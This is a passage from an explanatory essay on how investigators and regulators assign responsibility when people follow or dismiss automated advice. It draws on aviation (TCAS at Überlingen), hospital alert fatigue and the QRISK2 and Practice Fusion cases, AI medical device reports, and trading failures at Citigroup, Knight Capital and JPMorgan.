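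Seventeen months before Überlingen, a crew from another country and airline also followed a controller's instruction instead of a TCAS command. Under the substitution test, this supports the argument that the problem was not peculiar to the Überlingen crew. On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Japan Air Lines 747 to descend. Its TCAS then commanded a climb, but the crew kept descending while a DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS command. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's abrupt manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

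### Disagreements about the causes

Three of the states involved asked the BFU to publish their objections. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the air traffic control company's management. It argued that the findings could make individuals look at fault when their working environment had "conspired against them".

Russia agreed that the Tupolev had flown against its command but argued that the crew could not have complied, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. This argument fits the later command to climb faster better than the first command, which came as the descent was beginning. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. To do so, the Boeing's captain, who was alone at the controls for part of the descent, would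 have had to abandon a correct command because of radio instructions meant for another aircraft.

Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause: the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. The aircraft collided 110 feet below that level. Switzerland also asked for a finding that the original TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

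Each of the three objections would have shifted attention away from the objecting state's own people. The sequence of events was mostly undisputed, and the disagreement was over which parts of it should count as causes.

### What changed after the collision

Three months after the accident, the BFU sent ICAO its first recommendation, which was to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO rewrote its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

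The software changed too. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse a command, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending close to the same height, so the software did not reverse its commands. Version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse them in that situation. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "level off, level off". European rules required airliners already in service to have the new version by December 2015.

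The new rule makes it clearer that a pilot who disobeys the advice is in the wrong, while the new software is meant to protect the other aircraft even when some pilots disobey. Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre automatically unless the pilot intervenes.

### The San Francisco overdose

A 16-year-old boy in the children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was given 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. No rival authority was involved in the overdose. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor there, described the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

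The tablet contained 160 milligrams of the drug's reference ingredient, and the doctor entered "160" on the prescribing screen. But the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the computer calculated:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* recounts how a computer warned a doctor that an order for about 38½ tablets was an overdose. The doctor clicked past the warning, and the pharmacist did the same with a second one. Either of them could have stopped the order.

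The hospital's dispensing robot then packed the tablets. A technician who had to count out 39 packets for a single dose might have questioned the order.

According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. He had a major seizure but recovered.

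The barcode scan compared the tablets with the order, so it could not show that the order was wrong. The nurse followed wrong information from the same computer system whose correct advice the doctor and the pharmacist had dismissed. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) leaves out the dismissed advice and explains only that staff carried out the order because the electronic record gave that dose, which makes the overdose sound like a simple case of trusting a machine.

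### How the hospital explained the error

After the boy recovered, the hospital carried out a root cause analysis, a structured internal review. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the review found numerous faults in the system. Such reviews list weaknesses to correct and do not usually divide the cause between the people and the technology.

In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter gives the computer part of the responsibility, describing it as "acting partly as the perpetrator". He calls the doctor's mistake with the units a simple glitch and attributes the dismissed warnings to the number of alerts. In one month, doctors at UCSF received 30,000 computer alerts and pharmacists received 160,000, which is one every 16 seconds, day and night, across the whole pharmacy staff. This is the view of a senior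 doctor writing about colleagues, not the finding of an outside investigation with powers like those of HSSIB, but the number of alerts makes it plausible.

If a pharmacist needs 30 seconds to consider an alert properly, the month's 160,000 alerts would take about 1,330 hours, the full working time of eight people. The hospital could not reasonably have expected its pharmacists to do that alongside their other work.

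This case complicates the idea, drawn from the ship, the runway and the Panama hospital, that investigators criticise people when checking was their job. Checking doses is central to a pharmacist's job, and the computer had flagged the dose that needed checking, yet the published explanation concentrates on the system. It seems to matter whether people could realistically do the checking, as well as whether it was their job.

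### Alert fatigue

This problem is usually called alert fatigue. *Alert Fatigue*, from the US government patient safety service AHRQ PSNet, defines it as busy workers becoming desensitised to warnings and then ignoring them or failing to respond properly. It says this happens because there are many alerts and most have no clinical importance, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them.

An individual alarm from a bedside monitor can have little value. In a study described by UCSF (2014), the monitors of 461 adults in its five intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alarms over 31 days. RT Magazine reports that more than 1.1 million of these were for heart rhythm problems and that nearly 89 per cent of those were false, so a nurse who assumed that a rhythm alarm was false would usually have been right.

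Studies of medication alerts usually measure the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. A 2020 review by Poly and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, covered 23 studies and found average override rates between 46 and 96 per cent. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. In some hospitals, a high override rate therefore mostly reflects poor alerts, so the rate alone does not show that clinicians are careless.

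A high dismissal rate helps investigators apply the substitution test. If nearly every doctor dismisses nearly every alert, the doctor who dismissed this one behaved normally. But the average includes trivial alerts, so the relevant comparison is how often doctors dismiss warnings of a massive overdose.

That figure depends partly on whether they can tell such warnings apart. In Wachter's account, the box warning of a 39-fold overdose looked the same as one for a dose slightly over the limit. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a similar failure at a children's hospital where doctors overrode almost every alert. They missed an important warning because it appeared among many trivial ones, and the patient received a drug that caused a potentially lethal reaction. The hospital caught the mistake in time, and its staff then reviewed the alerts and turned off those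 they considered unnecessary. Outside medicine, a Citigroup trader dismissed a long list of warnings before sending a hugely oversized order in 2022.

### Testing the claim that the system taught people to ignore warnings

At Überlingen, the explanation extended beyond the crew because investigators found a contradictory instruction and documents that supported obeying it. In San Francisco, it extended beyond the doctor and the pharmacist because they received so many alerts and the serious ones stood out so little. The Tupolev's crew heard the command and discussed it but gave priority to another authority, whereas the clinicians probably never took in what the warning was about.

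As with automation bias, evidence that alert fatigue is common does not show that it caused a particular dismissal. The doctor might have been interrupted, or might have dismissed the warning even if there had been few others. Computer logs can help, because they may record how long the warning was open and how the same doctor responded to other serious warnings that week. A dismissal within a second suggests habit, while a mistaken judgement is more likely if the doctor opened the details first.

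Hospitals that have reduced their alerts can also provide a comparison. As an invented example, suppose doctors dismiss 90 per cent of severe overdose warnings when trivial alerts are common, and 30 per cent after the hospital has removed them. Using the formula for the share of decisions attributable to advice, the share of dismissals attributable to the excess alerts is:

(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67

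That would just pass the Australian bureau's threshold for a contributing factor. If removing the trivial alerts reduced dismissals only to 60 per cent, the share would be 33 per cent, and most of the doctors would have dismissed the warning anyway. This calculation has the same limits as the earlier one.

### The case for holding people to account

A rule that people must obey a warning has little force if unclear documents or too many alarms excuse anyone who breaks it. This is a particular problem for TCAS, because each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. The Boeing's captain followed his command correctly and died because the other crew did not follow its own. In 1992 a representative of US airline pilots told Congress that pilots wanted a system they could trust completely and would respond to "in a mandatory sense".

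The BFU accepted much of this. As well as clearer rules and better training, it recommended that ICAO use its audits to make sure that everyone with TCAS responded to it consistently. An airline can also review every recorded advisory and require a crew that disobeyed one to explain why. That makes pilots answer for their decisions without waiting for a collision, although punishing honest mistakes could make crews less willing to report them.

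Accountability of this kind is fair only when people can comply. Since 2003, pilots have had one clear command, a rule that it takes priority, and an exception for cases where obeying would be dangerous. The crew in 2002 had the command but no clear rule that it took priority. Requiring doctors to obey every medication alert would harm patients, because many overrides are correct. A hospital could reasonably require a doctor to explain overriding a warning about a 39-fold overdose, but it would first have to make that warning look different from the thousands that doctors are right to dismiss.

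## When one error reached many clinical decisions

The warnings in San Francisco concerned one patient. When faulty software gives the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, investigators can also ask how many more people were harmed than would have been with correct advice. Comparing large groups may answer that, even if investigators cannot say that the advice harmed any particular patient. The Panama overexposures involved 28 patients, few enough for experts to consider one by one. A heart-risk calculator in British general practice and a pain alert in American medical records affected far more patients.

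### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners (GPs) use the score to help decide whether to offer treatment such as statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2016 national guidance recommended offering statins when the score was above 10 per cent and lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. The threshold had been 20 per cent until 2014.

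In April 2016 the software company TPP found that the version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne, its medical records system, could give wrong scores. Geddes, in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, a letter from NHS England to GPs, blamed the way the calculator read patients' records. It could fill in its fields from the codes that practices use to record diagnoses and other facts, but TPP had matched some of those codes incorrectly. The scores may have been wrong since 2009. Doctors who cleared the fields and typed in the data themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online.

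The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, estimated that the fault could have affected 35 per cent of practices, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the fault affected up to 270,000 patients. NHS England expected an average practice to review up to about 100 of them.

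Tests suggested that the average error was small, so the main danger was to patients close to a treatment threshold. A score of 28 per cent instead of 30 would make little difference, but a score of 9 per cent instead of 11 could lead a doctor not to offer statins. NHS England therefore gave priority to people who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20 per cent to 20 or more. Practices also had to look for patients on statins whose new score was below 10 per cent, and who might never have needed the drug.

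### Why the harm could be measurable but not traceable

The new scores did not show exactly how wrong the old ones had been. TPP calculated the new scores from current records, and patients had grown older, developed new conditions or started treatment since the first calculation. For patients on statins, the drug had also lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new score. NHS England suggested telling these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be, and letting them choose whether to continue taking the drug.

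Even a perfect record of the old errors would not have identified the people they harmed. As an invented example, suppose the calculator shows 8 per cent for 10,000 people whose true risk is 12 per cent, and none of them takes statins. About 1,200 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Suppose that half would have taken statins if the score had been right, and that the drug would have cut their risk from 12 to 9 per cent. The expected number would then have been:

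5,000 × 0.12 + 5,000 × 0.09 = 1,050

The fault has caused about 150 heart attacks and strokes. For any one of the 1,200 patients, the probability that the advice was responsible is 150 / 1,200, or about 12.5 per cent. A court that judged the 1,200 claims separately on this evidence would reject them all, although about 150 were justified.

The number of patients also determines who could notice the problem. If researchers compared these 10,000 people with 10,000 similar patients whose scores were right, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 90, so a gap of 150 would stand out. A practice with 100 such patients would see about 12 heart attacks and strokes instead of 10 or 11, a difference too small to show that anything was wrong.

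Practices using other software could have served as a comparison for QRISK2 if their patients were similar. But the errors went in both directions. Some people probably took statins because their score was too high, which may have prevented a few heart attacks. Comparing totals would set that benefit against the harm to people whose score was too low, and could show little difference even if the fault had injured many patients.

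### How the regulator and the NHS described the harm

The MHRA (2016) concluded that the overall risk to the affected patients was low, but a low average risk can still mean many injuries in a large group. If the fault had caused a heart attack or stroke in one in every thousand of the 270,000 patients, 270 people would have been harmed. The MHRA did not publish such an estimate with its conclusion. TPP agreed to a review that would consider compensation for the extra work the fault created for practices.

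The organisations involved all stressed that the calculator only supported the doctor's decision. The MHRA described it as part of a doctor's overall evaluation, NHS England called it a "decision aid", and TPP told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that SystmOne presented it as "an advisory tool". These descriptions are accurate, but they are a weak reason for attributing the wrong decisions to the doctors. GPs use a calculator because they cannot reliably tell an 8 per cent risk from a 12 per cent risk by judgement. They could have found the fault by entering the data by hand, but automatic entry was meant to save them from doing that. The fault went uncorrected for about seven years across a large share of the country's practices, so by the substitution test, failing to notice it was normal.

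The one exception involved patients with certain conditions, including type 1 diabetes. Under the guidance, doctors were to treat them as high-risk without calculating a score. Withholding statins from such a patient because of a low score would have been a mistake even if the calculator had worked.

### The Practice Fusion pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free medical records software and earned money partly by selling sponsorship of its alerts to drug companies. An opioid maker paid it nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the maker "Pharma Co. X", but the department's *Purdue Pharma LP Pleads Guilty* identifies it as Purdue, which made OxyContin.

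The alert first prompted doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the alert suggested a longer questionnaire. It then called for a treatment plan and offered a menu that included opioids, physical therapy and other painkillers. The opioid entry mentioned the extended-release type that Purdue sold.

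The problem with the menu was what the companies had left out. It contained no false figure like a wrong QRISK2 score, and extended-release opioids are a proper treatment for some patients. But in March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read this advice but left it out of the alert. They had also discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. Practice Fusion predicted that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

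### What the prosecutors had to prove

A doctor signed every prescription, but prosecutors based their case on the advice. The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully seek or accept payment for "arranging for or recommending" the ordering of something that a federal health programme may pay for. That wording makes selling the recommendation a crime whether or not a doctor follows it. The second charge, conspiracy, required an agreement to break the law and at least one act to further it. Neither charge required prosecutors to show that the alert had changed a prescription or injured a patient.

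Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not receive them. From that difference, the US Department of Justice's charging document, *Information* (2020), inferred that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

The inference is plausible but not secure. The alert appeared when patients were in pain, so doctors who treated more pain would have seen it more often, and they would have prescribed more opioids even without it. The companies' figures do not resolve this. Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that doctors had shifted towards extended-release opioids since the alert began. A poster that the companies later presented in public showed opioids falling from 33.1 to 20.2 per cent of treatment plans, but it included no analysis of what doctors had actually prescribed.

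According to the US Department of Justice, doctors wrote "hundreds of thousands" of extended-release prescriptions after an alert, of which "tens of thousands" were additional. Taken literally, that means fewer than 100,000 out of at least 200,000 were additional, so less than half were attributable to the alert. Even if the prosecutors' figures are right, they are not enough on their own to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the alert caused any particular prescription.

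The companies' documents were much stronger evidence of what they intended. A Purdue employee, listing concerns about the project, wrote that "it can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions). That intent was punishable by law once money had changed hands, so prosecutors did not have to measure the effect, which would have been harder. The QRISK2 fault was an accident, so there was no intent to prove instead.

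Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims without any finding of liability. Some of those claims concerned other alerts and how the company had obtained certification for its software. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) covers only the company, so it does not resolve whether any doctor should have known better.

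### Reports about AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device incidents collects reports from thousands of places, so it might be a good source for finding shared faults. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of research on harm from healthcare AI, cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. A team based in Australia published the analysis in 2023. They started from a list of 508 devices, searched for reports made between 2015 and October 2021, and kept only devices they could confirm used machine learning. They then classified each report by its consequences and the main problem behind it.

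| Main problem | Reports | Reports describing harm | Share describing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 33 | 13 per cent |
| How someone used it | 18 | 10 | 56 per cent |

Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to describe harm as reports of device problems, but device problems accounted for 33 of the 43 reports of harm because they were reported far more often. Most device problems involved capturing data, often because of a mechanical failure, and few involved wrong advice. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 25 reports mainly involved errors by an algorithm.

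The reporting rules may explain part of the difference in harm rates. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could cause serious injury even if nobody was hurt, but they may never hear about a user's harmless mistake. The database would then contain many harmless device problems but few harmless use problems, making use problems look more dangerous than they are.

### How "use error" settles the cause

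Five of the 18 use problems involved a heart monitor sold to the public. Each user was having a heart attack when the monitor reported a normal heart rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, which can occur while the rhythm is normal. The manufacturer attributed all five events to use error because the instructions said the device was not meant to detect heart attacks.

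That explanation establishes that the monitor worked as specified, but it does not address whether the result changed what the user did next, or whether a clearer message would have. One user reported putting off emergency care because of the reassuring result. Another got the same result and called an ambulance two minutes later. An investigator would want to know what each user understood "normal" to mean, and whether the first would have called sooner if the screen had said the monitor could not rule out a heart attack, but nobody has an obvious reason to ask these questions once the manufacturer has recorded a use error.

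The label can then enter the statistics. Manufacturers had submitted 241 of the 266 reports. The analysts assigned each event one main problem, relying partly on the cause the reporter had identified, and could not check the reports independently. A count of use problems therefore partly reflects how often manufacturers blamed the user.

The database's categories do not solve this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports. Of these, 231 were filed as malfunctions, but many of those described user mistakes, such as using an expired test cartridge. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and classified 108 as potentially related to AI, but another 148 contained too little information to tell.

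Studies of recalls have similar difficulties. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, including 43 that manufacturers or regulators had recalled. They concluded that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but their figures show only that use problems were reported for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and wrong output for 10. A device could have all three problems, and none of them need have caused the recall. A study of 182 recalls of AI devices, which MedTech Dive covered in August 2025, found that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

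### Finding a shared cause in separate reports

England's safety investigators had the same trouble with electronic prescribing. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026, found 127 incident reports in a national database that attributed harm or danger to prescribing software. The reports gave little insight into how the software had contributed, and some did not make clear what had happened. HSSIB suggested that staff may not realise at the time that the software played a part, or may fear blame. The MHRA told the investigators that it had received no reports about electronic prescribing through its own scheme, which accepts reports only about medical devices, a category that excludes many prescribing systems.

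One fault that was eventually discovered was in the alphabetical list that staff used in some systems to record patients' allergies. Penicillin appeared close to penicillamine, a different drug, and some staff chose penicillamine by mistake. Doctors later prescribed penicillin-based antibiotics to patients who were allergic to them, which led to life-threatening reactions and at least one reported death.

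The same slip occurred in many hospitals, which suggests that the list was the cause, even though each case on its own looks like a mistake by whoever filled in the record. Correcting one person's mistake would not protect the next patient. The doctor who prescribed the antibiotic was further removed from the error and had been given no reason to suspect an allergy. A hospital pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert did not come until 2025.

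Hospitals that use the same software do not always share the same faults. HSSIB cites a testing programme which found that one manufacturer's system was much better at catching dangerous prescriptions in some hospitals than in others, depending on how each had set it up. In one case, a hospital had adapted its adult prescribing system for children without fully understanding the hazards. A four-year-old girl received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions. The 2026 report says only that a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. HSSIB's *Ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* states that the system did not identify the error and that the incident "contributed to" the bleeding.

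HSSIB has also recently launched an investigation into AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). In a briefing, *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson expects that coroners may need expert evidence on how an AI system's output informed a clinician's judgement and whether it contributed to a death. But an inquest usually concerns one death, so a coroner could hear this evidence without learning that the same output had misled clinicians elsewhere.

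## How trading post-mortems divide responsibility

HSSIB often could not tell from hospital incident reports how prescribing software had contributed to an error. Trading firms keep better records. Their systems log orders and warnings, so a regulator can reconstruct much of what a trader saw and did, sometimes to the second. But regulators mostly use these records to prove rule violations.

Most trading software carries out decisions rather than advising on them, so an investigator first has to separate what people decided from what the software then did on its own.

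| Case | What people decided | Advice they had | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | To send a huge order and override the warnings | A false value, 711 warnings and a correct total | Split up the order and began selling |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | How to install new code, and later to remove it | 97 emails that nobody acted on | Sent millions of unwanted orders |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | To build up very large positions | A risk figure that was too low | Calculated the figure |
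| Flash crash, 2010 | To sell 75,000 contracts through an algorithm | None at issue | Chose the time and size of each sale |

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for working out which shares to include was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system had two boxes for the size of an order, one for its value in dollars and one for units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, and the system created a basket of 349 orders totalling $444 billion.

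Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated. As the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts, the trader checked the value of the basket before sending it and got a false answer. The field the trader looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. That morning the price data was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price:

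58,000,000 × −1 = −58,000,000

The trader expected to see 58 million, checked only the field that showed it, and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8.56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did. The others were for soft blocks, which the trader could override, so only the soft-block warnings were advice. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down the list, which was 40 screens long.

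One soft warning concerned the total value of the basket, but it depended on the same missing price data, so it showed only that the total could not be found. It was at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A second box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls stopped much of the basket before and during the sale.

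| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program did not accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading program suspended others during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The people monitoring the sale did not stop it. The team that usually watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. While prices fell, the desk's staff phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

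At 9.07 the trader noticed a rapidly growing position in European shares on another screen, and then found the mistake. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 9.10, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the start of the sale. Both regulators wrote that the sale coincided with this fall, without stating that the sale caused it.

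### What the regulators found about the trader and the firm

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) called the trader's typing mistake the "immediate cause" of the error. But neither it nor the FCA named the trader. The FCA fined the firm, Citigroup, £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

The FCA's one firm finding about causation was that a hard block in the order system on the total value of a basket would have cancelled every order and prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. This but-for finding is unusually secure because it does not depend on what a person would have done. However, it applies only to very large mistakes, since a $4 billion limit would let through a mistaken basket of $3 billion, which is more than the program actually sold.

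The regulator was less definite about the warnings. It found that the box was badly designed and that a good one lets traders pause and reflect, but it did not find that a better box would have stopped this trader. That caution seems right. Alert fatigue might explain why the trader dismissed 711 warnings. It is less likely to explain why the trader dismissed the second box, which was short and gave a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, though by then the trader had seen what looked like confirmation that the order was for 58 million. An investigator applying the substitution test would want to know how often traders on that desk clicked through both boxes.

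The FCA described the false value in the facts of the case but did not list it among the firm's failings. It based the breaches on missing or weak limits, the design of the warnings and poor monitoring. Those failings explain how a mistaken order could reach the market. The false value, which was the only wrong advice in the case, probably does more to explain why the trader did not notice the mistake.

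The way the FCA calculated the fine also reflects its focus on controls. The regulator started with 15 per cent of the revenue that desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its block. It then reduced this figure for the firm's remedial work, its cooperation and its decision to settle. The fine therefore depended more on how long the London desk had gone without the block than on the loss in 2022.

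### Knight Capital's unread emails

Software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent orders nobody had approved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the orders to late July 2012, when a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

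When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting function without retesting Power Peg, so Power Peg no longer stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

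From about 8.01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", all before trading opened at 9.30. The emails could have helped, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. This was different from rejecting advice, because there is no sign that anyone considered the emails and decided to carry on.

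The SEC found that a procedure for monitoring these messages "could have prevented" the events. Its caution is reasonable. An engineer who read one of the messages might have wondered why the system still referred to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, but might also have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

In one attempt to fix the problem after the market opened, the staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. This decision passes the but-for test for part of the loss. The SEC attributed the poor response to the firm's lack of procedures for such an emergency, including guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

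The SEC based its case against Knight on a rule that requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of sending orders to the market. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it, and no automatic limit stopped trading when the firm's total exposure grew too large. Its main risk-monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits or raise an alarm when positions exceeded them, so anyone watching it had to know the limits already.

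According to the SEC, Knight had been in breach since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss. One breach was in an annual certificate, in which the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of certifying that its controls did comply. This unintentional drafting mistake can hardly have caused any of the unwanted trades. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

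### What a duty to maintain controls settles

Safety investigators have to judge which missing safeguards should have existed. In an enforcement case, the rules largely specify the required safeguards, so the regulator can hold the firm responsible without determining what caused the loss.

Hindsight can still affect the result. Rules often require "effective" controls, and after a $444 billion order, any limit that let part of it through is likely to look ineffective. The evidence against Citigroup was stronger because much of it dated from before the mistake. Its New York desk already had the missing block. The firm's internal auditors had reported weaknesses in its controls, and the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised those controls. In 2018, another trading incident in the same business cost $2.7 million.

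This approach lets a regulator act before anyone loses money. It also directs attention to safeguards against the next person's mistake. Citigroup added the missing block to its London order system 11 days after the incident.

The disadvantage is that a list of breaches does not explain the loss. The SEC listed a badly worded certificate alongside the absence of any control that could have stopped millions of orders. Readers can work out that the second mattered more, but they cannot tell how much more from a finding of breach. Investigators who are mainly looking for missing limits may also pay little attention to a misleading display, as seems to have happened with Citigroup's false value.

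Settlements limit what others can learn from these cases. Citigroup and Knight both settled, so there was no trial at which the firm could challenge the regulator's account or a trader could explain why a warning seemed unimportant. There were also few precedents to compare them with. The Citigroup case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority. The SEC's case against Knight was also a first for that regulator.

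### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can repay their debts. The bank conducted its own inquiry into the "London Whale" losses, named after Bruno Iksil, a trader in the office whose positions were large enough to move the market. People decided on the trades, and software produced a risk figure that managers used to decide whether the positions were too large.

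The figure was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan's version was an amount that losses should stay below on 95 of 100 trading days. If VaR exceeded a set limit, the office had to reduce its positions or get an exemption.

In January 2012 the office was over its limit and about to adopt a new VaR model. The model depended on spreadsheets, and one formula contained a mistake, described by the website Forensic Legibility. To measure how much a price or rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum instead. For a rise from 100 to 110, the two calculations are:

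correct: 10 / 105 = 9.5 per cent

mistaken: 10 / 210 = 4.8 per cent

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every movement. The portfolio looked less volatile than it was, which lowered the VaR.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) includes emails about the new model among its exhibits. In one, the writer estimated that the model would reduce the office's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and predicted that "limit issues should therefore cease". In another, the writer urged colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the staff who had to approve the model. The emails show that the people whose risk-taking the VaR figure was meant to limit were pressing for a model that would lower it, but not that anyone knew about the spreadsheet mistake.

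Treasury & Risk's *Iksil took big risks for years* (2012) reports that JPMorgan soon published the lower figure, giving the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million. In May the bank recalculated it with the old model and got $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The spreadsheet mistake cannot account for the whole difference, because the new model also included deliberate changes to the method.

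### Whether the model caused the losses

The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. If the bank had kept the old model, the office would probably have remained over its limit for much of that time. To conclude that the new model caused the losses, an investigator would also have to believe that managers would have enforced the limit.

The lower VaR figure probably made it easier for the portfolio to grow, but it is much less certain that a correct figure would have prevented the losses. The office's efforts to get the new model approved suggest that the limit was a real constraint. However, managers could grant exemptions, and the Senate subcommittee found that the office had disregarded several other signs of increasing risk, according to Investment Executive. The office might have disregarded a continuing VaR breach too.

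JPMorgan Chase's own investigators gave most weight to people. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) listed five observations, starting with the office's poor judgement, execution and reporting of problems to senior managers, and ending with the inadequate approval and introduction of the VaR model. This order is easier to defend than one based on blame alone, because the traders' strategy exposed the bank to the losses, while the model affected one of the checks on that strategy.

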